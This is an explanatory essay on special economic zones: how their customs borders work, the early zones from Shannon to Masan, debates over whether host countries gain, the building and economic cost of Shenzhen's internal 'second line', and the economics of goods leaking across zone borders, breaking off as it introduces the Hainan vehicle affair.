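# Special economic zones: walled economic experiments and how governments opened them

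## What is a special economic zone, and why would a government wall one off?

A special economic zone (SEZ) is a bounded area inside a country with its own, usually looser, economic rules. Firms in a zone may import materials without paying tariffs, pay less tax on their profits, hire workers on different terms or lease land that they could not legally lease elsewhere in the country. The rest of the country, where ordinary tariffs, taxes and regulations apply, is the domestic market. The best-known zone is Shenzhen, which China opened beside Hong Kong in 1980. Governments have mostly used zones to attract foreign factories and jobs, but some, especially China's, also used them to test rules they were not ready to apply nationwide. Some governments later extended the zone's rules to the whole country, while others have kept their zones walled off for decades.

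Zones are now common. *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter in the 2019 investment report of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, counted nearly 5,400 of them in 147 economies, more than 1,000 of them less than five years old. It included only places with a clear boundary, infrastructure support, and a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, which ordinary industrial parks lack. *Export Processing Zones*, a study for the OECD by Engman, Onodera and Pinali (2007), gives a figure of 79 zones in 25 countries for 1975. The two counts use different definitions, so the comparison is rough.

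Much of the early history concerns a narrower type, the export processing zone (EPZ), where firms import inputs duty-free on condition that they export most or all of what they make. Bost's 2019 research note, *Special economic zones*, puts the usual requirement at 80 to 100 per cent of output. Bost also found 82 different terms for zones around the world, most of them used in only one country. Chinese SEZs such as Shenzhen cover whole cities and relax far more than tariffs, and Engman and colleagues don't count them as EPZs.

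### Following one motor through a zone

A special economic zone has two borders. The "first line" separates it from foreign territory, and the "second line" separates it from the rest of its own country. These terms come from Chinese practice but apply equally well to a zone at an Irish airport or a Korean port.

Suppose a firm makes fans in a country with a 30 per cent tariff on electric motors. It pays $130 at home for a motor that costs $100 abroad, adds $60 for labour, local parts and profit, and has to charge $190 for the fan. A competitor in a country with no such tariff can sell the same fan for $160. The motor tariff therefore acts as an unintended tax on exporting fans.

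If the firm is in an EPZ instead, customs officers record the motor when it crosses the first line but suspend the $30 duty. The firm builds its fan and prices it at $160. If the fan goes abroad, back over the first line, the government waives the $30 permanently. If the fan goes to a shop in the country's own capital, it crosses the second line, where customs officers treat it as an import and charge duty.

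The amount of duty depends on the country. Customs may charge duty on the motor alone, which adds $30 and brings the fan to $190, the same price a firm outside the zone has to charge. In EPZs, according to Bost, the firm instead pays whatever an importer of the finished article would have paid. With a 40 per cent tariff on fans, that comes to $64 and a price of $224. The same rule favours the firm when the tariff on the finished article is low. At 10 per cent, it owes $16 and undercuts every fan maker outside the zone. American foreign-trade zones also assess duty on the finished product. By Engman and colleagues' figures, they took in goods worth $305 billion in 2004 and directly exported $19 billion, so they evidently serve American buyers more than foreign ones.

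The same motor is worth $100 on one side of the second line and $130 on the other, so anyone who can carry one across without telling customs pockets $30. Early zones were designed to prevent this smuggling. The economist Peter Warr's *The potential for export processing zones*, which draws on his fieldwork in Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Korea, describes the typical zone as a heavily fenced area, with customs officials on the perimeter and at the gates to stop duty-free materials from leaving.

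A government can also relieve an exporter of the $30 without a fence. Under a duty drawback, the firm pays at the port and claims a refund once it has exported the fan. Under a bonded-factory scheme, customs officers supervise a single plant, wherever it is. Both are more work for the administration and the firm than a fenced zone. Refunds often arrive months late, Engman and colleagues report, and bonded schemes often require a deposit up front, which is hardest on small businesses. A government with few reliable customs officers can use them more effectively by posting them all at one gate.

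### The early zones

Most histories of special economic zones begin at Shannon airport in the west of Ireland. Propeller planes crossing the Atlantic had stopped there for fuel, but jets could make the crossing without stopping. Shannon already had customs-free status under an Act of 1947, and in 1958 the Irish government began trying to attract factories to it. The record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1958), shows ministers proposing 25 years free of tax on profits for new export businesses, and a simple licence in place of ministerial regulations. In the Irish Statute Book, the *Customs-Free Airport (Amendment) Act, 1958* exempts licensed firms from the Control of Manufactures Acts, the 1930s laws that restricted foreign ownership of Irish industry. Under the *Finance (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act, 1958*, goods made at the airport from dutiable materials owed duty on entering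 any other part of the state from 1 January 1959. This supports the usual founding date of 1959, although the first industrial jobs, 440 of them, came in 1960.

India followed in 1965 at Kandla, a port in Gujarat. The zone freed exporters from import duty but left much of the Indian bureaucracy in place. According to Engman and colleagues, the Confederation of Indian Industry later complained that the country's twentieth-century zones had never addressed rigid customs procedures, demands for bank guarantees or the rules on foreign ownership.

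Engman and colleagues date Taiwan's zone at Kaohsiung harbour to 1965, as does Neveling in *A Global History of the Political Economy of Special Economic Zones*, while Bost gives 1966. The dates probably differ because Taiwan passed its zone law in 1965 and opened the zone the following year. The International Labour Organization, which lists Taiwan among its typical cases of an export processing zone, describes the incentives as duty-free equipment and inputs, relief from profits tax, and freedom from exchange controls. Kaohsiung grew to about 90,000 workers within a few years.

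Korea opened its zone at Masan in 1970. According to Warr, zones of this type exempted firms from duties and quotas on imported materials and often gave them a tax holiday of three to ten years. They also lifted restrictions on foreign ownership, sending profits abroad and employing foreign managers.

Mauritius passed its Export Processing Zone Act in the same year, according to both the OECD study and *Impacts of Special Economic Zones* (2009) by EPAR, a policy research group at the University of Washington. The Act let exporters anywhere on the island import their inputs duty-free, so it created no zone in the ordinary sense. The second line existed in each factory's accounts rather than as a physical boundary.

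Neveling thinks the sequence should start with Puerto Rico as the first zone. In 1947 it gave up on factories that served the local market and began using tax holidays and subsidies to attract manufacturers from the American mainland. Shannon's chairman visited Puerto Rico and Panama before setting up the Irish zone, which Neveling considers small and fairly unsuccessful. The objection is a good one for a history of tax incentives for factories that can easily relocate. It is weaker for a history of walled zones, because Puerto Rico offered its terms across the island and already traded with the mainland free of tariffs, so it had no second customs line to police.

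Neveling does change the account of how the model spread. From 1968 the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) promoted EPZs with technical assistance, publications and fellowships, and it ran the first feasibility study for Mauritius. Hundreds of its fellows trained at Shannon, including Jiang Zemin, later the leader of China, in 1981.

### What the wall was for

The countries that took up EPZs in these years mostly had young industries behind high tariffs. *Welfare impact of export processing zones on a small island economy* recounts how the government of Mauritius used import restrictions and protective tariffs in the 1960s to develop local manufacturing, a strategy economists call import substitution. Manufacturers who had grown up under this protection did not want to lose it, and Warr describes them as politically powerful. Much of the zone's appeal was that it left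 their protected home market intact. A foreign firm could sew shirts from duty-free cloth as long as it did not sell them locally.

Kenya and Tanzania restrict zone firms' domestic sales to protect local producers. Both let these firms sell up to 20 per cent of their annual output in the domestic market if they pay normal import duty, and Kenya may add a 2.5 per cent surcharge if the sales injure domestic producers. A government concerned only with revenue would have no reason to cap sales that pay full duty.

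Governments also had tariff revenue to protect. Tariffs are among the easier taxes for a poor state to collect, and it loses some of that income whenever goods from a zone enter the local market untaxed. *Export processing zones in historical perspective*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), gives two reasons why first-generation zones were enclaves: sealing them off kept foreign competition away from local industry and made them easier for customs officers to check.

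In China the wall had another purpose, which was to confine any failed reform to a few places on the south-east coast. Zeng (2012) writes in *China's Special Economic Zones and Industrial Clusters* that the authorities did not know what market reforms would do to a planned economy, so they opened only parts of it. Chen, in *Change and continuity in special economic zones*, likens the zones to containers and notes that they were far from the political centre. The zones went well beyond waiving tariffs. They tested investment laws and contractual employment, both of which the planned economy forbade.

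This containment argument fits China far better than Taiwan or Korea, as Chen acknowledges, because nobody had much doubt about what duty-free imports would do. A fence can also contain only some kinds of damage. It stops goods, but the cost of Bataan, the Philippines' first zone, fell on people who had never been near the place. The government chose an isolated site, built a $25 million dam to supply it with water, and gave firms guaranteed loans at artificially low interest. By Warr's figures, the firms financed over 90 per cent of their investment with these loans.

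Governments also use zones when national reform is politically difficult. In countries with weak governance, UNCTAD observes, policymakers often see a zone as the only feasible way to reform, or at least as a first step. A zone provokes less opposition than national liberalisation because the industries that would fight liberalisation keep their protection. In 2002, Japan started a programme of special zones for reforms that opponents had blocked at national level. By 2005 the programme had tried out 206 regulatory changes in 709 zones. But Engman and colleagues noted that special interests continued to stall key reforms inside the zones, so confining reforms to zones seems to weaken resistance but not eliminate it.

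A zone created to get around opponents of reform may end up serving their interests. Engman and colleagues warn that a moderately successful export processing zone can act as a "safety valve" by generating some exports and jobs, which reduces the pressure for reform and lets the government put off other changes.

A government's reason for walling off a zone affects whether the zone's success makes it more willing to remove the wall. If the wall was meant to contain a risky trial, it is no longer needed once the trial goes well. If it was meant to protect producers outside the zone, success strengthens the case for keeping it, because those producers have more to fear from the zone's factories as they improve. If reformers used the wall to get past a coalition that was blocking them, success could make opening more or less likely, depending on whether it wins over some of the coalition or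 merely leaves them comfortable with the wall.

### Does the country gain?

*An economic analysis of the duty-free zone* (Hamada, 1974) makes the classic economic objection that a zone can lower national income in a country that protects its own industry, even if the zone fills up with foreign factories. This seems odd, because the foreign firms bring their own capital and pay wages.

Small numbers show it. Imagine a country with 150 workers and 150 units of capital, all in use. A batch of garments takes two workers and one unit of capital; a batch of steel takes one worker and two units of capital. Each batch sells for $60 on the world market, but a 50 per cent tariff lifts the home price of steel to $90. The country makes 50 batches of each and imports whatever further steel it needs. At those home prices, competition fixes the wage at $10 and the return on a unit of capital at $40. (Garments: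 2 × $10 + $40 = $60. Steel: $10 + 2 × $40 = $90.)

A foreign firm in a new zone hires 15 workers at the going wage of $10. The rest of the economy now has 135 workers and still has 150 units of capital. To use all its workers and capital, it must make 40 batches of garments and 55 of steel. The garment industry, which needs no protection, therefore shrinks by ten batches, while the steel industry, which depends on a tariff to survive, grows by five. At world prices, output outside the zone falls from $6,000 to $5,700. The zone's workers bring home $150 in wages and the foreign owner takes the profit abroad, so the country is $150 worse off.

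The missing $150 is lost tariff revenue. The country makes five more batches of steel at home, so it imports five fewer, each of which would have brought in $30 in duty. The loss arises because the tariff has distorted the wage. Each worker who moves into the zone earns $10 there, but output outside the zone falls by $20 at world prices.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The protected industry must use more capital, the zone firm must pay no more than the ordinary wage and little or no tax, and the workers must all have had jobs already. Most of the theoretical papers that Engman and colleagues reviewed agreed with Hamada, with a few exceptions, such as when the foreign investment diversifies what the country produces. But if the 15 workers had been unemployed, production outside the zone would not shrink, and the country would gain up to $150 instead of losing.

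In *Export Processing Zones*, Warr (1989) treats the zone as an enclave, a patch of near free trade with few ties to the economy around it, and asks how it benefits the host country's residents. Capital moves into the zone, whereas textbook trade theory assumes that only goods cross borders, and the host country in effect exports its labour without the workers leaving home. The country gains the difference between their wages and what they could have produced elsewhere. It also gets foreign currency, because the firm has to change dollars into local money to pay them. The currency is an extra gain where the official exchange rate undervalues the dollar, as it often does in a protected economy. Rents, some taxes and sales of local materials add to the total. These gains have to be weighed against the costs of infrastructure, administration, cheap electricity and cheap credit.

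When Warr did this accounting for four Asian zones, those in Malaysia, Indonesia and Korea earned a positive return and Bataan a negative one. The Bataan figure somewhat understates the zone's return, since it includes the whole cost of the dam but leaves out the water and power the dam supplied to others. *Welfare impact of export processing zones on a small island economy* also found a large gain for Mauritius, where the labour force was growing quickly and jobs were scarce.

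Governments setting up zones in the early 1970s almost always said they wanted foreign currency, jobs and new technology. Warr found that where firms came, they brought currency and jobs but passed on little technology, because they bought few materials locally and most of those were simple. Governments also collected almost no tax from them. Firms got their tax holidays extended by threatening to leave, and in the Philippines, which gave generous deductions instead of holidays, some declared a loss every year for a decade while expanding their plants.

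Hamada and Warr disagree less than they first seem to. A zone benefits a country while it employs labour that would otherwise be idle. As industry grows and those workers find other jobs, wages in the zone stop being a net gain, and the economy moves closer to the case Hamada analysed. Warr adds an objection that applies even when a zone brings a net gain. The calculation compares having a zone with having none, under unchanged trade policy, but simpler customs procedures, clear regulations and duty-free inputs would also attract investors outside a zone.

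### Four ways to open a zone, and one way to end it

An opening is a government decision to reduce either the difference between the zone and the rest of the country or the barrier between them. Smuggling may also reduce the difference, but it isn't an opening because no government decided on it. Governments have opened zones in four ways, which are easy to confuse because newspapers and ministers tend to describe them all as "expanding" the zone policy. The earlier example of the fan makers helps distinguish them.

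| Decision | Duty on a motor in the original zone | Duty on a motor outside it | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the zone | None | $30, unless the new boundary takes the factory in | Moves outward |
| Creating more zones | None | $30, unless the factory is in a new zone | One for each zone |
| Extending the rules to everyone | None | None | May stay, with less to check |
| Removing the border | As before, on paper | As before, on paper | Gone |
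| Withdrawing the privileges | $30 | $30 | No duty left to protect |

Enlarging a zone or creating more of them counts as opening only in a weak sense, because more firms get the looser rules but the $30 gap at every boundary stays the same. India, for example, had approved 181 more zones by September 2006 under a new zone law that came into force that February, and another 200 applications were waiting. Full customs duty still applied to sales from any of these zones to the domestic market.

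Extension of rules means applying the zone's rules to the rest of the country. It can be partial. Warr records that the Philippines, Malaysia and Korea each allowed exporters outside their zones to import materials duty-free. A fan maker anywhere in the country could then import the $100 motor without paying the tariff if it exported the fan, but not if it sold the fan locally. Full extension would abolish the tariff on motors, which would make the zone pointless as a customs device.

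Removing the border usually comes after extension, because by then customs officers have little left to look for. The two steps can also happen separately. A government may stop checking people at the second line but keep checking lorries. If it stopped checking lorries while the $30 gap remained, large numbers of duty-free motors would leave the zone, and the tariff would have little practical effect. Mauritius had no fence to take down, so any real opening had to come through the rules.

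A government can also end the difference between a zone and the rest of the country by withdrawing the zone's privileges. This is not a kind of opening, although it closes the gap just the same. According to Bost, many countries gave up their tax breaks for free zones under pressure from international organisations, and firms inside now generally pay the same tax rates on profits as firms outside. A government that regrets its zones can't always withdraw their privileges, however. Ukraine stopped creating new zones in 2002, but it had granted privileges in some of the old ones for up to 60 years and could not easily take them back.

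## How was Shenzhen's internal border built, and what did it cost?

The Shenzhen zone had its own rules from August 1980, but its internal border, the second line, was not fully working until April 1986. The zone covered 327.5 square kilometres beside Hong Kong, about a sixth of what is now the city. The rest of the municipality, then mostly farmland, stayed under ordinary Chinese rules. The second line therefore ran through the middle of one city, and it continued to affect the people who lived and worked there after its original purpose had ended.

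### The rules of 1980

Zhang Siping, a former deputy mayor, told Xinmin Weekly for its 2020 retrospective *深圳特区40年* that a wave of illegal departures to Hong Kong around the Spring Festival of 1979 directly triggered the zone's creation. That April Xi Zhongxun, speaking for Guangdong province, asked the central leadership to let Shenzhen bring in foreign capital and build a processing zone. Deng Xiaoping, China's dominant leader, chose the name "special zone". The central government had no money to put into the zone, so it gave Shenzhen permissions instead.

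The National People's Congress' *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980) set out the permissions. Firms paid 15 per cent income tax, with further concessions for those that came within two years or invested at least $5 million. They could import machinery, parts and raw materials duty-free and send after-tax profits abroad. Land stayed in state ownership, but investors could use it for a period and a fee that depended on their business.

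The labour rules broke most sharply with the planned economy, in which a state job was normally a job for life. Zone firms could test applicants before hiring them, sign contracts with them and dismiss them under the contracts' terms. Workers could also resign. The premier, Zhao Ziyang, toured Shenzhen in August 1981. According to *Shenzhen*, a progress report by the Hong Kong government's Political Adviser's Office, his sharpest criticism was of officials who interfered in business decisions. He also wanted labour reform to follow economic laws rather than the "iron rice bowl", the Chinese term for guaranteed employment.

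The same regulations required zone firms to sell their products abroad. To sell in the rest of China, they needed approval from a provincial committee and had to pay customs duty. But the regulations did not provide for a fence, or for checking Chinese travellers between the zone and the interior.

Deng, Xi and Zhao all supported the zones, as did Gu Mu, who oversaw them for the central government. The most powerful doubter was Chen Yun, who had great influence over economic policy. Chen did not reject the zones outright, but he worried that they would repeat the problem of the foreign concessions, the districts of Chinese ports that foreign powers had governed under their own laws from the 1840s. *中國經濟特區成敗* (Wang 2013), a history of the dispute over whether the zones had succeeded, describes how Chen had a paper on the origins of the concessions sent to every province in February 1982, with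 a note to watch for the same problem in the zones. Deng disliked the tone of the meeting where this happened and deliberately kept quiet.

Guangdong's leaders at first preferred to build and say little. By June 1982 they also needed to defend the zones, and scholars met in Shenzhen to rebut the charge that these were new foreign concessions, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Behind the disturbance of Donghu Liyuan estate* (2023).

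One defence of the zones was that they could be contained. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *China's economic relationship with Hong Kong* (1982) contains a summary of an article by a Chinese writer named Fang, who called the zones a "restricted capitalism". Fang thought the risk of contamination was slight because the zones were a pin-prick on the map of China, and promised that the state would clearly segregate them to protect everywhere else. A fence was therefore useful politically as well as for collecting duty, because the zones' supporters could point to it when answering people who shared Chen's fears.

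### Building the line

A government meeting on the zones in 1981 proposed that Shenzhen mark off its boundary as soon as possible. That September a Shenzhen official, Cao Xizhe, told a Hong Kong newspaper that the city would build a wire fence and a customs post at Buji, north of the town. Cao put the cost at about 200 million yuan, then about $115 million, and said the main purpose was to keep people without Shenzhen residence from living in the zone, because fines had not deterred them. Hong Kong officials reported this in a November paper, now in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, and thought the expense made a complete fence unlikely in the near future.

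The State Council, China's cabinet, approved a control line seven months later, in June 1982, and work began that month. According to the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Construction of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022), which draws on the city archives, the whole length was to have physical defences, without relying on hills or other natural barriers. The plan had 85 projects, including inspection stations on six roads, two police posts on the coast, and a patrol road along the foot of the hills with a barbed-wire fence, lighting and telephone lines.

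Between 1979 and 1982, China moved some 20,000 members of the army's Engineering Corps to Shenzhen, many of them from secret industrial sites in the interior. Taomo Zhou, in *From the Third Front to the Second Line*, describes how these soldiers helped the border guards put up the fence, hauling railings of 700 to 800 kilograms uphill by hand. The army disbanded the corps in 1983, and many of its members later lost the state jobs they had received in Shenzhen.

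Construction of the line ran behind schedule. In February 1983, Chinese officials told Hong Kong visitors that it would open in the second half of that year instead of in March, according to *Border Liaison with PRC Officials* (1983), a Hong Kong government memo. The builders did not finish the main work until July 1984. Trial operation began on 1 August 1984, the line passed its state inspection in March 1985, and full operation started on 1 April 1986. The line was 84.6 kilometres long, and Yicai Global's *China to Destroy Shenzhen Special Economic Zone Wall to Foster Local Development* gives the fence's height as 2.8 metres.

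Sources differ on the number of crossings. According to the 1983 memo, there would be six major checkpoints and 13 small ones. The city's history lists 17 checkpoints and 23 gates for farmers whose fields lay across the line. Hong Kong officials reported six customs offices and 29 checkpoints in 1986, and later accounts mention 16 land checkpoints. The sources probably differ in part because they counted different things. For instance, the 29 checkpoints reported in 1986 may be six road stations plus the 23 farm gates.

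The zone operated for more than five and a half years without a fully working second line, and for nearly four of those years without even a trial one. Its population grew quickly in that time. In 1981 officials told visitors that it would rise from 71,000 to 300,000 by 1990. *China's Special Economic Zones and Open Coastal Cities*, a government brief from about 1986, already put it at 400,000, with the caveat that this might include temporary construction workers. Yee's 1992 thesis, *Economic and urban changes in the Shenzhen special economic zone, 1979-1986*, gives almost half a million by the end of 1986 and ranks Shenzhen first among Chinese cities for foreign investment. If Cao was right that the fence was mainly for keeping out new residents, a few hundred thousand had already moved in before it was fully working.

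The delay also complicates Shenzhen's reputation as a sealed experiment, because much of the early growth that made the zone famous came before it was sealed. Critics were already complaining then that the zone depended on reselling imports to the interior.

### Getting goods and people across

From 1986, customs officers at the second line checked that untaxed foreign materials and consumer goods stayed in the zone. For a zone factory that wanted customers elsewhere in China, the approval rule was a bigger obstacle than the duty. The fan maker in the earlier example could offer to pay all the duty it owed and still not get permission to sell in Guangzhou.

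Hong Kong government officials writing in 1986 thought that a major aim of the line was to stop goods moving in both directions. Chinese goods were entering the zone to be exported outside official channels, and foreign goods were passing through it into the rest of China. Closer supervision would make it harder for Shenzhen to act as a regional trading centre by using its special trading rights. The officials concluded that Beijing wanted the zone to turn from trading back to industry, one of its original purposes.

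This fits what Chinese leaders were saying by then. In February 1985, according to Wang, Gu Mu gave Shenzhen three years to become a zone based on industry and export earnings. The explanation is less complete for China's original decision to build the fence, since Cao had talked mostly about residents. But according to an early note in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, the boundary was expected to check tax-free goods as well as people. Probably both purposes were there from the start, and controlling the trade in goods had become more urgent by the time the line opened.

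The second line could also let China relax the first, because officers who can stop untaxed goods on their way inland have less need to tax them on arrival from Hong Kong. Gu Mu said in April 1984 that Shenzhen would immediately become a free port once it had its own currency and the second line was on trial. China put off the currency in 1985 and never issued it, so Gu's prediction was never tested.

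The main control on people was the border pass. China had required passes near the Hong Kong border since 1951, and rules that Guangdong issued in March 1986 applied the system to the new line. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Remembering the Shenzhen frontier permit* (2022) lists the documents each group needed. Visitors from elsewhere in China needed a pass made out for the Shenzhen zone. Residents of the zone carried a resident card, and people from outside who worked there carried a temporary residence card or a pass. Villagers living beside the line had a separate permit for its footpath gates.

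A worker who wanted a job in the zone first needed a letter from the factory, then applied for a pass at the police bureau in their home county. The pass generally lasted less than a year. At a road checkpoint, bus passengers got off, walked through an inspection hall, showed their papers and got back on, while officers dealt with the driver separately. Police wanted to stop people from travelling through Shenzhen to cross illegally into Hong Kong, so the second line also took some pressure off the first.

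In 2003 the authorities let people apply for a one-year pass with only an identity card, abolished the factory letters and exempted some groups. From 2005 an identity card was in practice enough for ordinary travellers. The State Council extended the zone to the whole city in 2010 but did not approve the line's abolition until 2018, and the checkpoints stayed until after that approval. As the paperwork eased, queues became the main burden of crossing. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Cancellation of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022) reports that more than 1.1 million vehicles and 5 million people a day passed through the 16 land checkpoints in this last period.

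### Firms just outside the fence

Gu, Hu and Li (2026) try to measure a less visible cost of the border: its effect on where firms set up, in *The Spatial Effects of Labor Mobility Restrictions*. The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its tests are stronger than others.

Gu and colleagues compare places just inside the fence with places just outside it. Comparing the whole zone with everywhere outside would reveal little about the fence's effect, because the zone lay next to Hong Kong and contained the old town and the best-known electronics district, so it would have attracted firms with or without a fence. The researchers divide the city into 7,550 squares, each 500 metres on a side, and use about 5.5 million business registrations from 1970 to 2020 to count the new firms in each square every year. They then fit one curve to the squares inside the zone, showing how the number of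 new firms changes with distance from the fence, and another to the squares outside.

If the fence made no difference, the two curves should meet at it. Any gap between them is an estimate of how being on one side rather than the other affects a location. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if everything else that matters to firms, such as terrain or distance to a port, changes gradually across the line.

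New firms were most common deep inside the zone and became scarcer towards the fence. Just beyond it their number jumped up, then declined again with distance. The main estimate, which uses squares within 10 kilometres of the line, works out at about 19 per cent more new firms immediately outside than immediately inside. In economic censuses from 2004, 2008 and 2013, employment just outside was roughly double. (The employment figures use the whole city, and some squares had no jobs at all, which makes exact percentages unreliable.)

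Surprisingly, more firms settled just outside the fence than a few hundred metres away inside it, even though for much of the period firms outside gave up the zone's low tax rate and duty-free imports.

The size of the jump is much less certain than its direction. The estimate is 19 per cent when a flexible curve is fitted on each side, about 66 per cent with an intermediate curve, and about 35 per cent with a straight line.

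Gu and colleagues check several other explanations. Parts of the line follow hills, but the jump is larger in the flat west of the city than in the mountainous east. The share of built-up land does not jump at the line, and the share of suburban industrial land is slightly smaller outside, which would tend to reduce the jump. Moving the line two kilometres north or south on the map makes the jump disappear. In 1994 the city stopped approving new export-processing projects inside the zone and told existing ones to move out. That policy could have produced the same pattern, but processing firms registered before then were already more common outside.

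The check on ordinary district borders is less reassuring. If any administrative boundary can produce a jump, the fence may not have caused the one found there. Gu and colleagues test eight other borders between Shenzhen districts and conclude that such borders do not generally matter. Six of the eight show no clear jump, but the other two show statistically strong jumps, both larger than the main estimate at the fence.

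### Was it the workers?

They attribute the jump to access to labour. A factory just outside the fence could hire people from the surrounding towns, who needed no pass and didn't have to queue at a checkpoint. A factory just inside had to draw on the smaller workforce within the zone or find outside workers willing to do the paperwork and make the detour.

If this explanation is right, industries that use a lot of labour should have avoided the inside edge more than industries that rely on machinery. The labour-heavy industries avoided it by about 7 per cent and the machinery-heavy ones by about 3 per cent. The difference, which Gu and colleagues describe as substantial, is only about as large as its margin of error, so this test gives the explanation weak support.

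A second test uses phone location data from late 2024 to identify where people live and work. Gu and colleagues compare pairs of places that are equally far apart by car, allowing for how many people live in one and work in the other. Pairs on opposite sides of the old line had 15 to 30 per cent fewer commuters than pairs on the same side, depending on the statistical method. This is good evidence that the line still divides the city's labour market, even after the city removed checkpoints and built roads and metro lines across it. The data can't show how large the effect was in the 1980s or 1990s, when the pass was hardest to get.

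They also checked whether weaker firms had ended up outside the fence, but found no jump in productivity, sales or profits there.

Land is the alternative explanation that their tests do least to rule out. The city began taking over village land inside the zone in 1991, but villages outside kept theirs until 2004. Village collectives had a strong incentive to build cheap factory space and rent it out. The land-use test compares how much land of each type lay on either side of the border, but not who controlled it or what they charged. Cheap village workshops and easier hiring would both have drawn factories, especially labour-intensive ones, to the same strip of land.

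The gap in the number of existing firms widened from about 50 per cent in the 2008 census to about 80 per cent in the 2013 census, although the increase is small enough to be chance. If passes had kept firms out, the gap should have narrowed once passes became easy to get. Gu and colleagues estimate the jump in new firms year by year and find that it lasts well beyond 2010 and into the years after the line's abolition. They attribute this to agglomeration, the tendency of firms to settle near existing suppliers, customers and workers. The crowded checkpoints must also have played some part, since the line still slowed people down until 2018. The registration data end in 2020, so they cover only two years after the abolition.

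### Putting the wall back

To estimate the cost for the whole city, Gu and colleagues model Shenzhen in 2024, when it had nearly 18 million people, and then add the wall back. Workers in the model choose where to live and work based on wages, rents, local amenities and travel time. Firms choose how many people to hire and how much space to rent. In the model, the wall only adds travel time. Commuters who cross it must pass through a checkpoint, which usually means a detour, and may wait there for up to 30 minutes.

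In the model, the detour alone reduces the city's population by 5 per cent, or about 900,000 people. With a 30-minute wait, the loss is 7.7 per cent, or about 1.4 million. People leave because they can move elsewhere in China when Shenzhen becomes a worse place to live and work. About a third of the loss comes from weaker agglomeration, as a smaller and more divided workforce makes firms less productive and neighbourhoods less attractive.

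Jobs inside the old zone fall by 11 to 18 per cent, depending on the wait at the crossing, compared with 2 to 3 per cent outside. Wages inside rise by 4 to 9 per cent because firms have fewer workers to choose from. More people move inside to avoid the crossing, which raises housing rents there, while industrial rents fall. The border would therefore do the most damage to the firms that the original zone was created to attract.

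These figures don't estimate what the wall cost in the 1980s, when the zone had fewer than half a million people and most of the cross-city commuting in the model did not exist. But the simulated wall is also less strict than the real one was then, because every worker in the model can cross if they accept the delay, whereas a worker in 1986 who couldn't get a pass couldn't legally cross at all. The model also assumes that zone firms sell only to outside markets and leaves out customs duty and smuggling, so it doesn't measure any benefit the fence had from stopping goods.

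## What leaked across zone borders, and why?

Goods leak out of a zone when someone can sell them outside for more than they cost inside and expects to get them across the second line. Only part of the profit comes from avoiding the tariff. Governments that protected their industries often rationed foreign currency too, so anyone who could get dollars at the official rate had an extra advantage.

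A colour television shows how the parts add up. The 80 per cent duty in this example is the lower of the two rates China charged on colour televisions in 1985, according to a government table translated in JPRS's *China Report* (1986), an American translation series. The other numbers are invented.

The set costs $200 in Hong Kong. The official exchange rate is 3 yuan to the dollar, but few inland buyers can get dollars at that rate, and the black-market rate is 4. An ordinary inland importer therefore pays 800 yuan for the set, plus 480 yuan in duty, which customs officers calculate on the official value of 600 yuan. Assume the set sells inland for this total, 1,280 yuan. A trader in the zone pays no duty. Transport costs 40 yuan, and officers seize one set in ten, so on average the trader loses a tenth of the selling price.

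| Yuan per set | Trader with official-rate dollars | Trader with black-market dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price inland | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Cost in the zone | 600 | 800 |
| Transport | 40 | 40 |
| Average loss to seizures | 128 | 128 |
| Profit | 512 | 312 |
| Share of sets officers must seize to end the profit | 50% | 34% |

If the government cut the tariff to 20 per cent, the inland price would fall to 920 yuan and the trader with black-market dollars would lose 12 yuan on each set. The trader with official-rate dollars would still make 188 yuan, or 80 yuan with no tariff. Access to cheap dollars can therefore keep goods leaking even after the tariff is removed.

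The risk of seizure also costs the trader 128 yuan a set, so the trader would gain from paying an officer any smaller bribe that guaranteed safe passage.

In official collusion, the people who are supposed to stop the goods let them through, for example in return for a bribe, or trade in them themselves. In plain smuggling, the trader deceives the officers, for instance with a hidden compartment or a false declaration. Goods can also leave through a legal loophole, where the rules permit each step but the result is what the border was meant to prevent. The large Chinese cases mixed these methods.

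### Shenzhen as a trading post

Shenzhen was supposed to earn foreign currency by exporting what its factories made. In 1983 it imported $604 million of goods and exported $120 million, according to a Hong Kong government paper in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1986). The zone accounted for 2.8 per cent of China's imports but only 0.5 per cent of its exports.

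The Hong Kong officials concluded that consumption in Shenzhen could not explain the zone's trade deficit of $484 million. Traders were reselling imports to other parts of China, and people from nearby counties and provinces were coming to Shenzhen to shop. A new city would run a deficit even without this leakage, because it has to import machinery and building materials before its factories can export anything. Foreign investors had put about $580 million into Shenzhen by the end of 1984, and some of that money would have paid for such imports.

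The sales figures support them. Final sales in the zone were 1.25 billion yuan in 1983. Even divided among the 400,000 people the zone had about three years later, that is more than 3,000 yuan each, several times an average annual wage in China.

Inland shoppers and traders had to pay for all this in a currency that foreign suppliers would accept. The officials thought that foreign currency from the rest of China probably financed the deficit, along with foreign investment and spending by tourists, mostly from Hong Kong. Foreign currency left the inland provinces to pay for televisions, and the zone used up foreign currency that it was meant to earn.

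Much of the trade across zone borders took place without smuggling. Under tax rules issued in 1984, sales tax was generally due on goods imported tax-free into a zone if they were then taken inland. But for most of the boom the second line was not yet working, so there was no complete chain of checkpoints to collect the tax. Government bodies also got access to the zone by setting up inside it. By about 1986, provincial authorities and 27 central departments had established more than 2,000 enterprises and other organisations in Shenzhen, only 500 of them industrial. Zone factories also sold inland. In 1984, over 70 per cent of Shenzhen's output went to the domestic market, although firms needed approval to sell there.

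Chinese goods also passed through the zone on their way abroad. As late as the first nine months of 1988, only about half of Shenzhen's exports were made locally. Its firms bought the rest elsewhere in China and resold it overseas. Hong Kong officials thought this entrepôt trade, the resale of goods with little or no processing, was probably still the mainstay of the zone's economy.

### The Hainan vehicle affair

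The largest known leak of the 1980s came from Hainan, a tropical island off China's south coast that did not become an SEZ until 1988. In 1984 it was a mainly agricultural region of Guangdong province, with 5.9 million people and poor roads, ports and telephones.

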